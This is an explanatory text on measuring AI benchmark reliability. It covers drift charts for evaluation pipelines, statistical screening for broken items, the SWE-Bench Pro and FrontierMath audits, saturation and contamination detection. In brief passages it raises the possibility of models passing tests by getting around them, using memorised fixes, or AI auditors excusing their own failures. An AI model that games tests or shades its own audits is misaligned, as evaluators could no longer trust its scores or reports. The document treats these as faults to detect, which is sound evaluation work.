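Known answers can expose a fault that has been present from the start. To notice a new fault, evaluators can rerun the same model on the same tasks at regular intervals. Laboratories similarly keep an object, called a check standard, and measure it repeatedly. NIST's *How are bias and variability controlled?* lists three likely causes of a lasting change in the readings: the laboratory's reference standards changed, the object itself changed, or someone altered the procedure.

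If the results of a reference run shift, the tasks or their answers may have changed, the supposedly fixed model may have changed, or the harness may be running differently. NIST recommends watching the spread of the readings as well, because a wider spread can mean that the laboratory has lost control of its surroundings. In an evaluation, an overloaded server could widen the spread.

Suppose a fixed model usually scores 60%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run. That is about the noise that Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified. The evaluator first converts each new score into a number of standard deviations:

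z = (score − 60) / 1.5

On a Shewhart chart, the evaluator plots each result and raises an alarm if z is above 3 or below −3, which here means a score above 64.5% or below 55.5%. As with the Shuttle's thresholds, normally distributed noise alone exceeds these limits 0.27% of the time, or about once in 370 runs.

Suppose a fault lowers the model's true average to 58.5%, a shift of one standard deviation. The lower limit is still two standard deviations below the new average, so a run falls below it only 2.3% of the time, and the chart takes about 44 runs on average to raise an alarm. Each run is compared with the limits separately, so even ten slightly low scores in a row don't raise one.

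### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the deviations:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the result of run t, and the sum S starts at zero. The evaluator subtracts an allowance k from every result so that ordinary noise does not build up, and S never goes below zero. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. A good choice for k is half the shift the evaluator wants to catch, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. This sum detects rises, and a second sum that uses −z(t) in place of z(t) detects falls.

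Here is the second sum for seven invented runs after an update to the harness, with k = 0.5 and h = 5:

| Run | Score | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2% | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 58.5% | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 57.6% | −1.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 59.1% | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 57.9% | −1.4 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 58.5% | −1.0 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 57.3% | −1.8 | 5.1 |

No score came near the Shewhart limit of 55.5%, but the cumulative sum passed 5 on the seventh run. The sum also helps to date the fault, because it began to rise seven runs earlier, just after the update. The scores in those runs averaged about 1.8 points below normal, a rough estimate of the size of the shift.

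*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, gives the average number of runs before each chart raises an alarm. The second column below converts the shifts to percentage points for the example.

| Shift in standard deviations | Shift in points | Shewhart chart, limits at 3 | CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 155 | 38 |
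| 1 | 1.5 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for large shifts, so engineers often use both. The rule for pollution monitors similarly has one limit for five days and another for a single day.

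An evaluator could instead average nine runs at a time, which cuts the standard deviation to 0.5 points. A shift of 1.5 points is then three standard deviations, and the Shewhart chart detects it after two batches on average, or 18 runs, compared with about 10 for the CUSUM.

After a repair, it makes sense to watch more closely in case the repair has failed. Restarting the sum at h/2 instead of zero cuts the average time to detect a remaining shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 runs to 6.35. It also makes false alarms slightly more frequent, at one in every 430 runs instead of 465.

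These figures assume that the evaluator knows the normal average exactly. If the 60% average came from five runs, its standard error would be 1.5/√5, or about 0.7 points, which is nearly half a standard deviation. In the table, an error of half a standard deviation sets off the CUSUM after 38 runs on average, even though nothing has changed. Watching many tests also multiplies the false alarms. With nightly runs, one CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 15 months, but twenty give one about every 23 nights.

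### What drifts in practice

**Hosted models.** The reference model has to stay the same, which an evaluator cannot guarantee if another company runs it. An open model on the evaluator's own computers is a better check standard, but it cannot reveal changes made by the companies that host the other models. Running one reference model of each kind helps show where a change came from. If both scores fall, the tasks, the harness or the grader has probably changed. If only the hosted model's score falls, its provider is the more likely cause.

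Even an unchanged model can score lower when the server is busy. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly in heavy traffic. They had not measured this formally, but they recommend spreading runs over several times and days. A reference run always scheduled for a quiet hour, such as 3 a.m. on Sundays, would give steady scores and miss the problem.

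**Model graders.** A grader that uses a hosted model can change when the provider updates the model or when evaluators edit the grader's instructions. Rerunning the grader on the same hand-marked answers after each update or edit shows whether its verdicts have changed, without the variation that new attempts at the tasks would add.

Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show what to do with old results. A change in the first number means that the tasks or the agents' environment has changed, so evaluators must rerun the models. A change in the second number means that only the grading has changed, for example because the developers adjusted a model grader, so evaluators can regrade the saved attempts. After a change in the third number, such as for a correction to the documentation, the old scores remain valid.

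Time and hardware limits affect models differently. On one Terminal-Bench task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models first install a large set of standard software. Under a tight memory limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and never reach the limit. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and leading models now rarely run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes did, and it generated more than three times as much text as Claude Opus 5.

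The size of the effect also depends on the test. When Anthropic repeated its memory experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points, compared with a 6-point spread on Terminal-Bench. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher cut-off, far enough apart to absorb short spikes but close enough that the scores at the two settings differ only by noise.

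The Terminal-Bench experiment also suggests charting the infrastructure error rate alongside the score. Tripling the cut-off reduced that rate from 5.8% to 2.1% with no clear change in the success rate, so charting it could have revealed a fault that would not have shown in the score.

Terminal-Bench stored complete copies of its task environments to keep their software fixed. Nine tasks still became outdated because they relied on resources that agents reached over the internet. Zhu and colleagues advise test makers to freeze the whole environment at release and avoid live websites. They also recommend stopping an evaluation when an outside service fails, so that the failures do not count against the model.

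**Missing tasks.** A score also moves when the set of tasks changes. Epoch AI mentions that 23 SWE-bench Verified problems are missing from OpenAI's results, which leaves the full score uncertain by up to 4.6 points, about three times the standard deviation in the example above. The effect is worse if the missing problems are unusual, for instance if they involve large programs, which are harder both to run and to fix.

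Test makers also remove tasks on purpose. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped eight tasks, two because all the latest models solved them and two because models refused them. Dropping tasks that a model always passes lowers its average score, even though its ability hasn't changed. Before comparing a new run with an old one, the evaluator should recompute both scores using only the tasks included in both runs.

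### The range of the reference model

A reference run tests the pipeline only on tasks the reference model can solve. Suppose the model solves 30 of 100 tasks, and an update breaks ten tasks it has never solved. Its score stays at 30%, so the control chart shows no change. A stronger model that would have solved eight of those ten tasks would score 8 percentage points too low.

Similarly, several Terminal-Bench tasks that no model had solved turned out to be solvable after the 2026 repairs. A chart of any model's score would not have shown those faults, because a task the model always fails adds zero to the score whether it is hard or broken. Conversely, if a test is so easy that the reference model scores 100%, the model's score cannot rise when the grader starts accepting wrong answers.

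Reference models should also vary in how they work. A lower memory limit may not affect the score of a model that uses little memory, and a limit on length may not affect one that writes short answers. NIST requires a check standard to be of the same type as the objects that the laboratory normally measures. For an evaluator, that means including at least one recent model and replacing it as models improve. The evaluator should run the old and new references alongside each other for a while to establish the new model's normal score before retiring the old one.

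Reference solutions can test the pipeline on tasks that no available model solves, and deliberately wrong answers can test the grader on those tasks. But a new model may try an approach that the test makers never considered, or find a way to score without doing the task, and no earlier reference run will have tested the pipeline against either.

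## Wrong answer keys, broken graders and tests that have become too easy

Models' answers can reveal faults in a test that the test makers' own solutions don't reveal. If dozens of models have taken a test and the weakest pass a question that the strongest fail, the question or its answer key is probably wrong.

One such item, from the AI safety test AIR-Bench, checks whether a model will write an insulting stereotype. It asks, in thick Australian slang, for a character who is a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. Models that missed the slang wrote about actual birds and scored better than models that understood the request.

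Reviewers could find faulty questions by reading the whole test, but MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. To find grading mistakes, they would also have to read the models' answers. They can use the pattern of passes and failures to decide where to look first.

### Three statistics from a table of answers

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, containing 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They assume that a model's total score contains everything the test can reveal about its ability, as people implicitly do when they report only an average. If the answers are otherwise independent, it follows that

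probability of a right answer = σ(θ − z)

where θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty and σ is the S-shaped curve from the ability scale of Ho and colleagues. Statisticians call this the Rasch model. Since every question gets easier as ability rises, no question should have a negative correlation with another question or with the total.

Truong and colleagues test this with three statistics:

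- The item-total correlation is the ordinary correlation between a question's column and the total scores.
- The tetrachoric correlation treats each right or wrong answer as a hidden continuous score that fell above or below a cut-off. It estimates how closely the hidden scores on two questions are related. Each question gets the average of its correlations with all the others.
- The scalability statistic Z adds up a question's covariances with the other questions and compares the sum with what chance would typically produce. With n models, Z = √(n − 1) × (sum of the covariances) / √(sum of the products of the two variances in each pair).

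In this invented example, six models answer five questions, and question 5 has the wrong answer in its key:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Model F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Item-total correlation | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.70 | −0.74 | |
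| Z | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −3.0 | |

The average total is 2.5. The two models that passed question 5 have totals of 2 and 1, so their deviations from the average add up to −2. The squared deviations add up to 1.33 for the question's column and 5.5 for the totals, which gives

item-total correlation = −2 / √(1.33 × 5.5) = −0.74

The totals include question 5, which hides part of the problem, just as including the coding score in its own prediction did. The correlation between question 5 and the total of the other four questions is −0.88.

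Questions 1 and 4 are perfectly consistent, because no model passes the harder one and fails the easier one. Their ordinary correlation is still only 0.2, since one is very easy and the other very hard. Tetrachoric correlations allow for this difference in difficulty, but they need data from more than six models.

The tetrachoric correlation between two questions is simple to calculate when half of the models pass each one. If a share p of the models pass both, the correlation is sin(2π(p − 0.25)). Suppose 40 of 80 models pass each question. If 30 pass both, p is 0.375 and the correlation is 0.71. If only 10 pass both, the correlation is −0.71, and at least one of the questions is worth checking.

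### Fifty suspects from each of nine tests

The researchers applied the method to results from HELM, a public leaderboard.

| Test | Subject | Models | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 90 | 997 |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | Mathematics | 79 | 271 |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | Medicine | 79 | 252 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | Medicine | 79 | 261 |
| MMLU, five other subjects | Chemistry, econometrics and others | 79 | 565 |
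| MedQA | Medical board exams | 91 | 998 |
| OpenBookQA | Common-sense knowledge | 91 | 500 |
| ThaiExam | Thai school and investment exams | 40 | 560 |
| AIR-Bench | AI safety | 41 | 5,693 |

On each of the nine tests, reviewers examined the 50 questions with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. The reviewers included two medical professionals, a native Thai speaker and one of AIR-Bench's original authors. The highest share of flagged questions with real flaws on any test was 84% (42 of 50). For comparison, an earlier review had labelled 88 of the 997 GSM8K questions invalid, so 50 chosen at random would have included about four invalid ones.

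The flaws varied widely. Software that extracted the Thai exams from images misread a seven as a three. A medical answer key had lactate in the blood falling during intense exercise, when it rises. On one GSM8K question the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

Grading faults like that one were far more common than wrong keys. The researchers checked the first 100 GSM8K questions and found about 30 invalid. One was ambiguous, one had a wrong key and the other 28 had grading problems. The earlier review found so few invalid questions partly because it had not looked for grading problems. These problems can change how models rank because they depend on how each model writes its answers. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the revision and second from the top after it.

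Many faults can remain even when most of the 50 flagged questions are truly invalid. GSM8K has 88 known invalid questions, so even a perfect list of 50 would contain only 57% of them. Each of the three statistics also missed some invalid questions that the others caught.

The method works best with many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations. That is far fewer than the thousands of students who take a school exam, and models' answers contain less independent evidence because models resemble one another more than students do. A new and difficult test may have results from only a handful of models, so it is hard to screen when its faults matter most.

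Checking how well each question correlates with the total score misses some faults, however many models are tested. If every model fails a question, its scores don't vary and so can't correlate with anything, which makes an impossible question look the same as a very hard one. And if a grader rejects decimals on most of a test's questions, the total score partly measures whether a model writes "7" or "7.00". The affected questions then correlate well with the total, and the correctly graded ones look odd.

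Screening can also produce false alarms. If models that are good at medicine tend to be worse at coding, a sound medical question in a mostly coding test will correlate negatively with the total score. An evaluator can reduce this problem by screening each subject separately.

### Comparing the statistics

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue proposed another statistic, the signed isotonic R², in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (March 2026). For each pair of items, it measures how much of the variation in one can be explained by a rising function of the other. In the table above, three of the four models that passed question 2 also passed question 3, and neither of the other two did. Predicting 0.75 for the first group and 0 for the second explains half of the variation in question 3, so the value is 0.5. An item with a reversed key gets values at or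 below zero and ranks at the bottom of the list.

The researchers compared the statistics by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad item ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is what guessing would score).

| Statistic | High-school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Ordinary correlation with other items | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
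| Tetrachoric correlation with other items | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Correlation with the total of the other items | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Z | 0.788 | 0.871 | 0.871 |

The differences are negligible on two of the three tests. On the third, high-school mathematics, the new statistic is clearly better than the tetrachoric correlation, but the ordinary correlation does nearly as well. The comparison is also not entirely independent, because some of the labels come from the earlier work by Truong and colleagues, whose reviewers examined questions that the tetrachoric correlation had flagged.

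The new statistic also takes less computing. Tetrachoric correlations for GSM8K took about 190 seconds, while all the other item-to-item statistics together took about 22. Both are trivial next to the computing needed to run the models, so an evaluator gains far more by using any of these statistics than by choosing the best one. None of them identifies the cause, so a person still has to read the item.

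### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

SWE-Bench Pro asks models to add features to real software projects. Hidden tests check that the feature works and that the model has not broken anything else. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which it had stopped trusting partly because of contamination. Within eight months, the top score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then examined the tasks.

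An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected each project's code, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts. They repeated this several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before reading the filter's analysis. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the test), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

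The faults fell into four main groups. Some hidden tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. Some instructions left out a requirement that nobody could reasonably have inferred, and others pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

One task required a table of contents in an exact format. Its examples began each line with one space, but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

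These mistakes arose because the test makers took the tasks from the history of public software projects, where a programmer usually writes tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues. Nobody intended those tests to accept every valid solution from someone who had not seen the discussion.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The real share could be higher, because both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks and would have missed any faults in the other 445.

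### FrontierMath before and after its repair

The FrontierMath audit was similar in scale but led to a corrected test instead of a withdrawal. Epoch AI began with an AI-assisted review in May 2026 and followed it with a human one. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose but the ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led at the release in June, scoring 87% on Tiers 1–3, the main part of the test, and 88% on the harder Tier 4.

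GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the corrected FrontierMath problems than on the old ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 50% on the old Tiers 1–3 and 38% on the old Tier 4. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists 82% and 59% on the corrected problems.

Most of this rise would be expected if models could not pass the faulty problems. Of the 300 original problems in Tiers 1–3, 128 were faulty, which left 57.3% sound. A model that scored 50% overall by solving only sound problems solved 50/57.3, or about 87%, of them. The same calculation for Tier 4, where 62% of the problems were sound, gives 61%. Both predictions are close to the new scores, although the repaired problems may differ in difficulty from the ones that were always sound.

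The ranking barely changed because faulty problems that no model can pass reduce all the scores by about the same factor. On GSM8K, by contrast, the grader accepted the way some models wrote numbers but not the way others did.

Earlier repairs to FrontierMath had shown how much a single problem can affect scores on a small test. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a grader fault in one of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and a wrong problem statement in another. It regraded saved answers to the first and found that five model configurations had solved it. It gave the corrected version of the second to every model that had scored above 10%, and two solved it. GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both problems, which raised its score by about 4 percentage points.

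At the same time, Epoch found a mistake in a public sample problem. Several models had been marked wrong for answering 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written. Pass/fail scores would have shown only that these models failed, so an evaluator should also look at the answers marked wrong. Models often choose the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question, but they are unlikely to arrive at the same twelve-digit number by chance. When several strong models agree on an answer like that and it differs from the key, either they share a mistake or the key is wrong.

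Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields, needed similar repairs. A 2026 revision called HLE-Verified put 689 questions into a separate set because reviewers could not determine whether they were sound. Seven leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the revised test.

### False ceilings

Impossible items cap the score, and people can easily mistake that cap for the limit of what models can do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) tried to estimate how many Tier 1–3 problems today's models could solve with enough attempts. GPT-5 solved 29% in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. The gain shrank with each doubling of the number of runs, from 5.4 points to 1.5. Across all runs, the models together had solved 57% of the problems at least once.

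Epoch AI estimated that unlimited attempts would bring this to at most 70%. It knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be safe, which left about 20% that seemed too hard for current models. But the audit eight months later found errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, so most of what had looked like difficulty was probably faults in the test.

Epoch took ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, without success. That result is expected both when a problem is very hard and when its answer key is wrong, so more attempts could not have revealed the mistake, and a person had to check the problems.

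A score is also suspicious if it is higher than the solvable tasks allow. If 30 of 100 tasks are impossible, a model that solves all the others will score 70%, so a model that scores 75% must have been marked as passing at least five impossible tasks.

We can apply this check to SWE-Bench Pro, where the top score is 80.3%. Subtracting all the broken tasks would put the ceiling too low, because those with lenient tests are easier to pass than they should be. The table separates these from the other broken tasks, assuming that the reviewers judged every task with lenient tests to be broken.

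| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Main fault: tests too lenient | 30 (4.1%) | 69 (9.4%) |
| Other broken tasks, which a sound solution may fail | 170 (23.3%) | 180 (24.6%) |
| Ceiling if no model can pass those | 561 (76.7%) | 551 (75.4%) |
| Passes at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Passes above the ceiling | 26 | 36 |

By either count, the top score is above the ceiling. Random variation in the choice of tasks can't explain the excess, because the ceiling and the score refer to the same 731 tasks. The number of suspicious passes is probably larger than the excess, since the model is unlikely to have solved all the other tasks. In the agent-assisted count, a sound solution may fail on 170 tasks, which leaves 561 others. If the model passed 90% of those 561, about 505, then its remaining 82 passes came from the 170.

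But the excess does not prove cheating. OpenAI says the strict tests reject many working solutions, so some could still pass. A model could have guessed an unstated requirement from similar code in the project, or ignored a misleading instruction. The reviewers could also have been wrong about some tasks. Less innocent explanations are that the model had memorised the original fix from the public project or found a way around the tests.

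To tell these apart, an evaluator can list the passes on supposedly impossible tasks and read the transcripts. In the table-of-contents task, for example, the evaluator would check where the model got the idea of using two spaces. A convention in nearby code would be a good reason to use them. If nothing in the project suggests two spaces, the model may have seen the answer before.

### When a sound test becomes too easy

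A saturated test loses its value even if every item is correct, because the score barely responds to further differences in ability.

On the S-shaped curve, a small gain in ability raises the score by an amount proportional to score × (1 − score). That product is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. The test is about a fifth as sensitive at 95% as at 50%, and about a twenty-fifth as sensitive at 99%.

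The random error in the score also shrinks near the top, but more slowly. For a test with n items,

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / n)

For a score of 95% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or about 1 percentage point. Dividing the standard error by the score's sensitivity to ability gives the uncertainty in the estimate of a model's ability, which is 2.3 times as large at 95% as at 50%, and five times as large at 99%. At 95%, the test would need about 2,600 items to be as informative as 500 items are at 50%.

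If two models' scores each have a standard error of 1 point, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a gap of less than about 2.7 points could easily be chance. Comparing the models item by item helps somewhat. Suppose one model fails 25 of 500 items and the other fails 20, with 15 failures in common. Then the first fails 10 items that the second passes, and the second fails 5 that the first passes. The difference of 5 items has a standard error of √15, or about 3.9, so it is still well within chance.

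Faulty items do the most damage when the best models score close to the maximum. If 5% of the items on a 500-item test have wrong keys, a model that answers every item correctly scores 95%. A model can score higher only by giving some of the wrong answers in the key, so the ranking at the top may favour models that make the same mistakes as the test makers.

### The range of METR's tasks

A saturated test like METR's can produce an extremely long time horizon instead of a score near 100%. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the model passes most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies near or beyond the end of the data, and small changes in the results can move it a long way.

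METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, blames saturation in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* for the very wide uncertainty range around Claude Opus 4.6's result, and adds that the times humans need for long tasks were more often guessed than measured. In a reply to the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, METR conceded that the model's real time horizon was too long for its tasks to measure accurately.

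Only five of the 228 tasks in the set that spring would take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) states that none would take more than 30. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Five tasks are too few to establish much, even though METR runs each task six times, because repeated runs of one task are not independent. GPT-5, for example, always passed about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon and always failed another third. Suppose a model either always passes or always fails each long task, with an even chance of either. It will pass between one and four of the five about 94% of the time, so almost any result is compatible with a success rate of 50%. One broken task among the five would also cap the success rate at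 80%.

The scale is also uneven at the short end. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than shorter ones. A rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

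In November 2026, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). It also found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a set of tasks that could measure horizons four times as long would become too easy in about seven months.

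METR also added open-ended tasks, where models still have plenty of room to improve. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks postpone saturation, but their scores depend on human judgement, which is harder to check than a program's output.

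### Models that audit their own tests

AI systems did much of the work in both the SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath audits. Truong and colleagues also used OpenAI's o1 to review the first 100 GSM8K questions, and 98% of the questions it flagged as invalid really were. One objection is that a model should not help decide which of its own failures count. It may reject a correct answer key because it can't solve the problem, or approve a wrong key because it makes the same mistake.

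The two large audits give some reassurance that AI reviewers aren't excusing models' failures on a large scale. If they were, people should have rejected many of their findings. Instead, the engineers found more broken SWE-Bench Pro tasks than the agent-assisted review did. Epoch's AI-assisted review flagged about a third of the FrontierMath problems, and the final figure was 42%. A person can check a specific complaint, such as an extra space or a wrong step in a proof, without trusting the model that made it.

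The greater risk is that an audit looks mainly at failures. OpenAI's filter used traces of failed attempts, which are a good guide to tests that are too strict. A test that is too lenient produces a pass, which gives nobody a reason to complain. The two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro differed most on lenient tests, by 39 tasks compared with only 10 on the other faults. The engineers found more than twice as many tasks with lenient tests as the other review did.

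An audit that removes only one kind of faulty task can make a score less accurate. Suppose a test has 80 sound tasks, 10 that are impossible and 10 that anyone can pass, and a model's true success rate on sound tasks is 60%. The model passes 48 of the sound tasks and all 10 of the easy ones, for a score of 58%. If auditors remove only the impossible tasks, the score rises to 58 out of 90, or 64%, which is 4 points too high instead of 2 points too low.

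Auditors can guard against this by having people check a random sample of the unflagged items, including ones that models passed. If a sample of 100 from SWE-Bench Pro's 445 unflagged tasks contained no faults, the auditors could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the 445, or 13 tasks, were faulty. Using auditing models from several developers would also help, although the models' errors overlap. If the auditors publish every change with all the models' old and new scores, outsiders can see whether the corrections favour the developer whose model did the auditing.

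## Test answers in the training data

An evaluation with a correct answer key and a reliable grader can still give a false score if the model's training data included the answers. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet, where test makers also publish their questions. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data.

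A contaminated model does better on the published test questions than on other questions of the same kind, so its score overstates what it can do. Unlike a constant bias, this error affects only some questions. A gas sensor with a similar fault might read 10 points too high when the concentration is near 20%, 50% or 80%, and correctly at all other values. An engineer who tested it only at those three concentrations would think it read high everywhere. Testing it at 21% might not reveal the mistake, because 21% may be too close to 20%. Similarly, whether new questions reveal contamination depends on how much they differ from the published ones.

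### How the answers get in

*Excess Separability* (2026) lists four ways test answers can enter training data: through an exact copy of the item, a paraphrase, the document the item was based on, or a later discussion of the test. Synthetic data, which is generated by one model and used to train another, can add more paraphrases if the first model has memorised the test. Developers can also accidentally include test questions in their training tasks. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was in the training tasks for the open model Olmo 3 until its developers fixed the mistake.

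*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts the routes by which test answers reach a model according to what would have blocked them. The table shows the routes that operate during training. The paper's fifth type covers answers that a model finds during the test.

| What the model learned from | Example | Would a private test have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The item, in any form | A copy, translation or paraphrase | Yes |
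| The item's source | Published case reports behind a private medical test | No |
| A later outcome | A forecasting question whose answer became known before training ended | No |
| The pattern | Many word problems with the same structure | No |

### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to search the training data for text that also appears in the test. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for shared sequences of 13 words, and for GPT-4 it looked for shared strings of 50 characters. Developers may use different settings, so their contamination rates may not be comparable. A match can also be harmless. A reading test that quotes Wikipedia will match training data that includes Wikipedia, even if none of the test's questions have leaked.

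Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely search it for test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for MMLU questions instead. It flagged a question if a page contained the right answer and at least 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. A match shows that the question could have been in a model's training data, but not that it was.

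Overlap searches also miss most paraphrases. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for differently worded examples that would still teach a model to solve a test item. A program selected passages with similar meanings, and a language model judged whether they matched. Every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a set from the programming site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

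The MBPP figure is less alarming than it looks. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers often write, and a model that learned it from ordinary code has learned some programming. A more worrying result comes from Spiesberger and colleagues, who trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half left out of training. When they reduced the duplicates to about 4 in 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the rate in real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

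Accuracy did not improve on a separate test of detective puzzles, but that test was a weak control because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on it. If the result is right, the sensor's error ranges near 20%, 50% and 80% overlap. New questions of the same type would then also give inflated scores, and the problem would show up only on a different test.

### Marker strings and recitation

Test makers can put a unique random string, called a canary, in every file of a test. Developers can then remove any document that contains the string from their training data, and outsiders can check whether a model can complete it. A string of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that completes one was almost certainly trained on it. But the string may have come from a page about canaries rather than from the test. The method also fails if someone copies the questions to a forum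 without the string.

Evaluators can also give a model the beginning of a test item and ask for the rest, which requires only ordinary access to the model. A long, exact continuation is strong evidence of memorisation unless the text is predictable or widely quoted. Failure to produce one is much weaker evidence that the model did not train on the item. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) supplied 40% of each question and found that the method worked when a model had trained on the original wording but performed far worse when the model had trained on paraphrases.

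### The order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) describes a way to detect a memorised test file without looking at the training data. A model that has memorised the file will often give the published order of the questions a higher probability than other orders. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should show no such tendency.

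An auditor computes the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for m random orders. If k of the random orders are more likely than the published one, then

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

With 99 random orders, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100. Reaching one in a million would take about a million random orders, which is too much computing, so Oren and colleagues also divided the file into 50 blocks and measured how much more likely each block was in its published order than in an average random order. A t-test on the 50 differences can give very small p-values with far less computing.

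To find out how many copies of a test set must be in the training data before the contamination test detects it, researchers trained a small model on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. The contamination test detected all seven sets that appeared 10 or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In a second experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

Among the public models tested, the clearest sign of contamination was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a science test. But this was one of nearly 40 comparisons, and correcting for that many lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0013, so the result is borderline.

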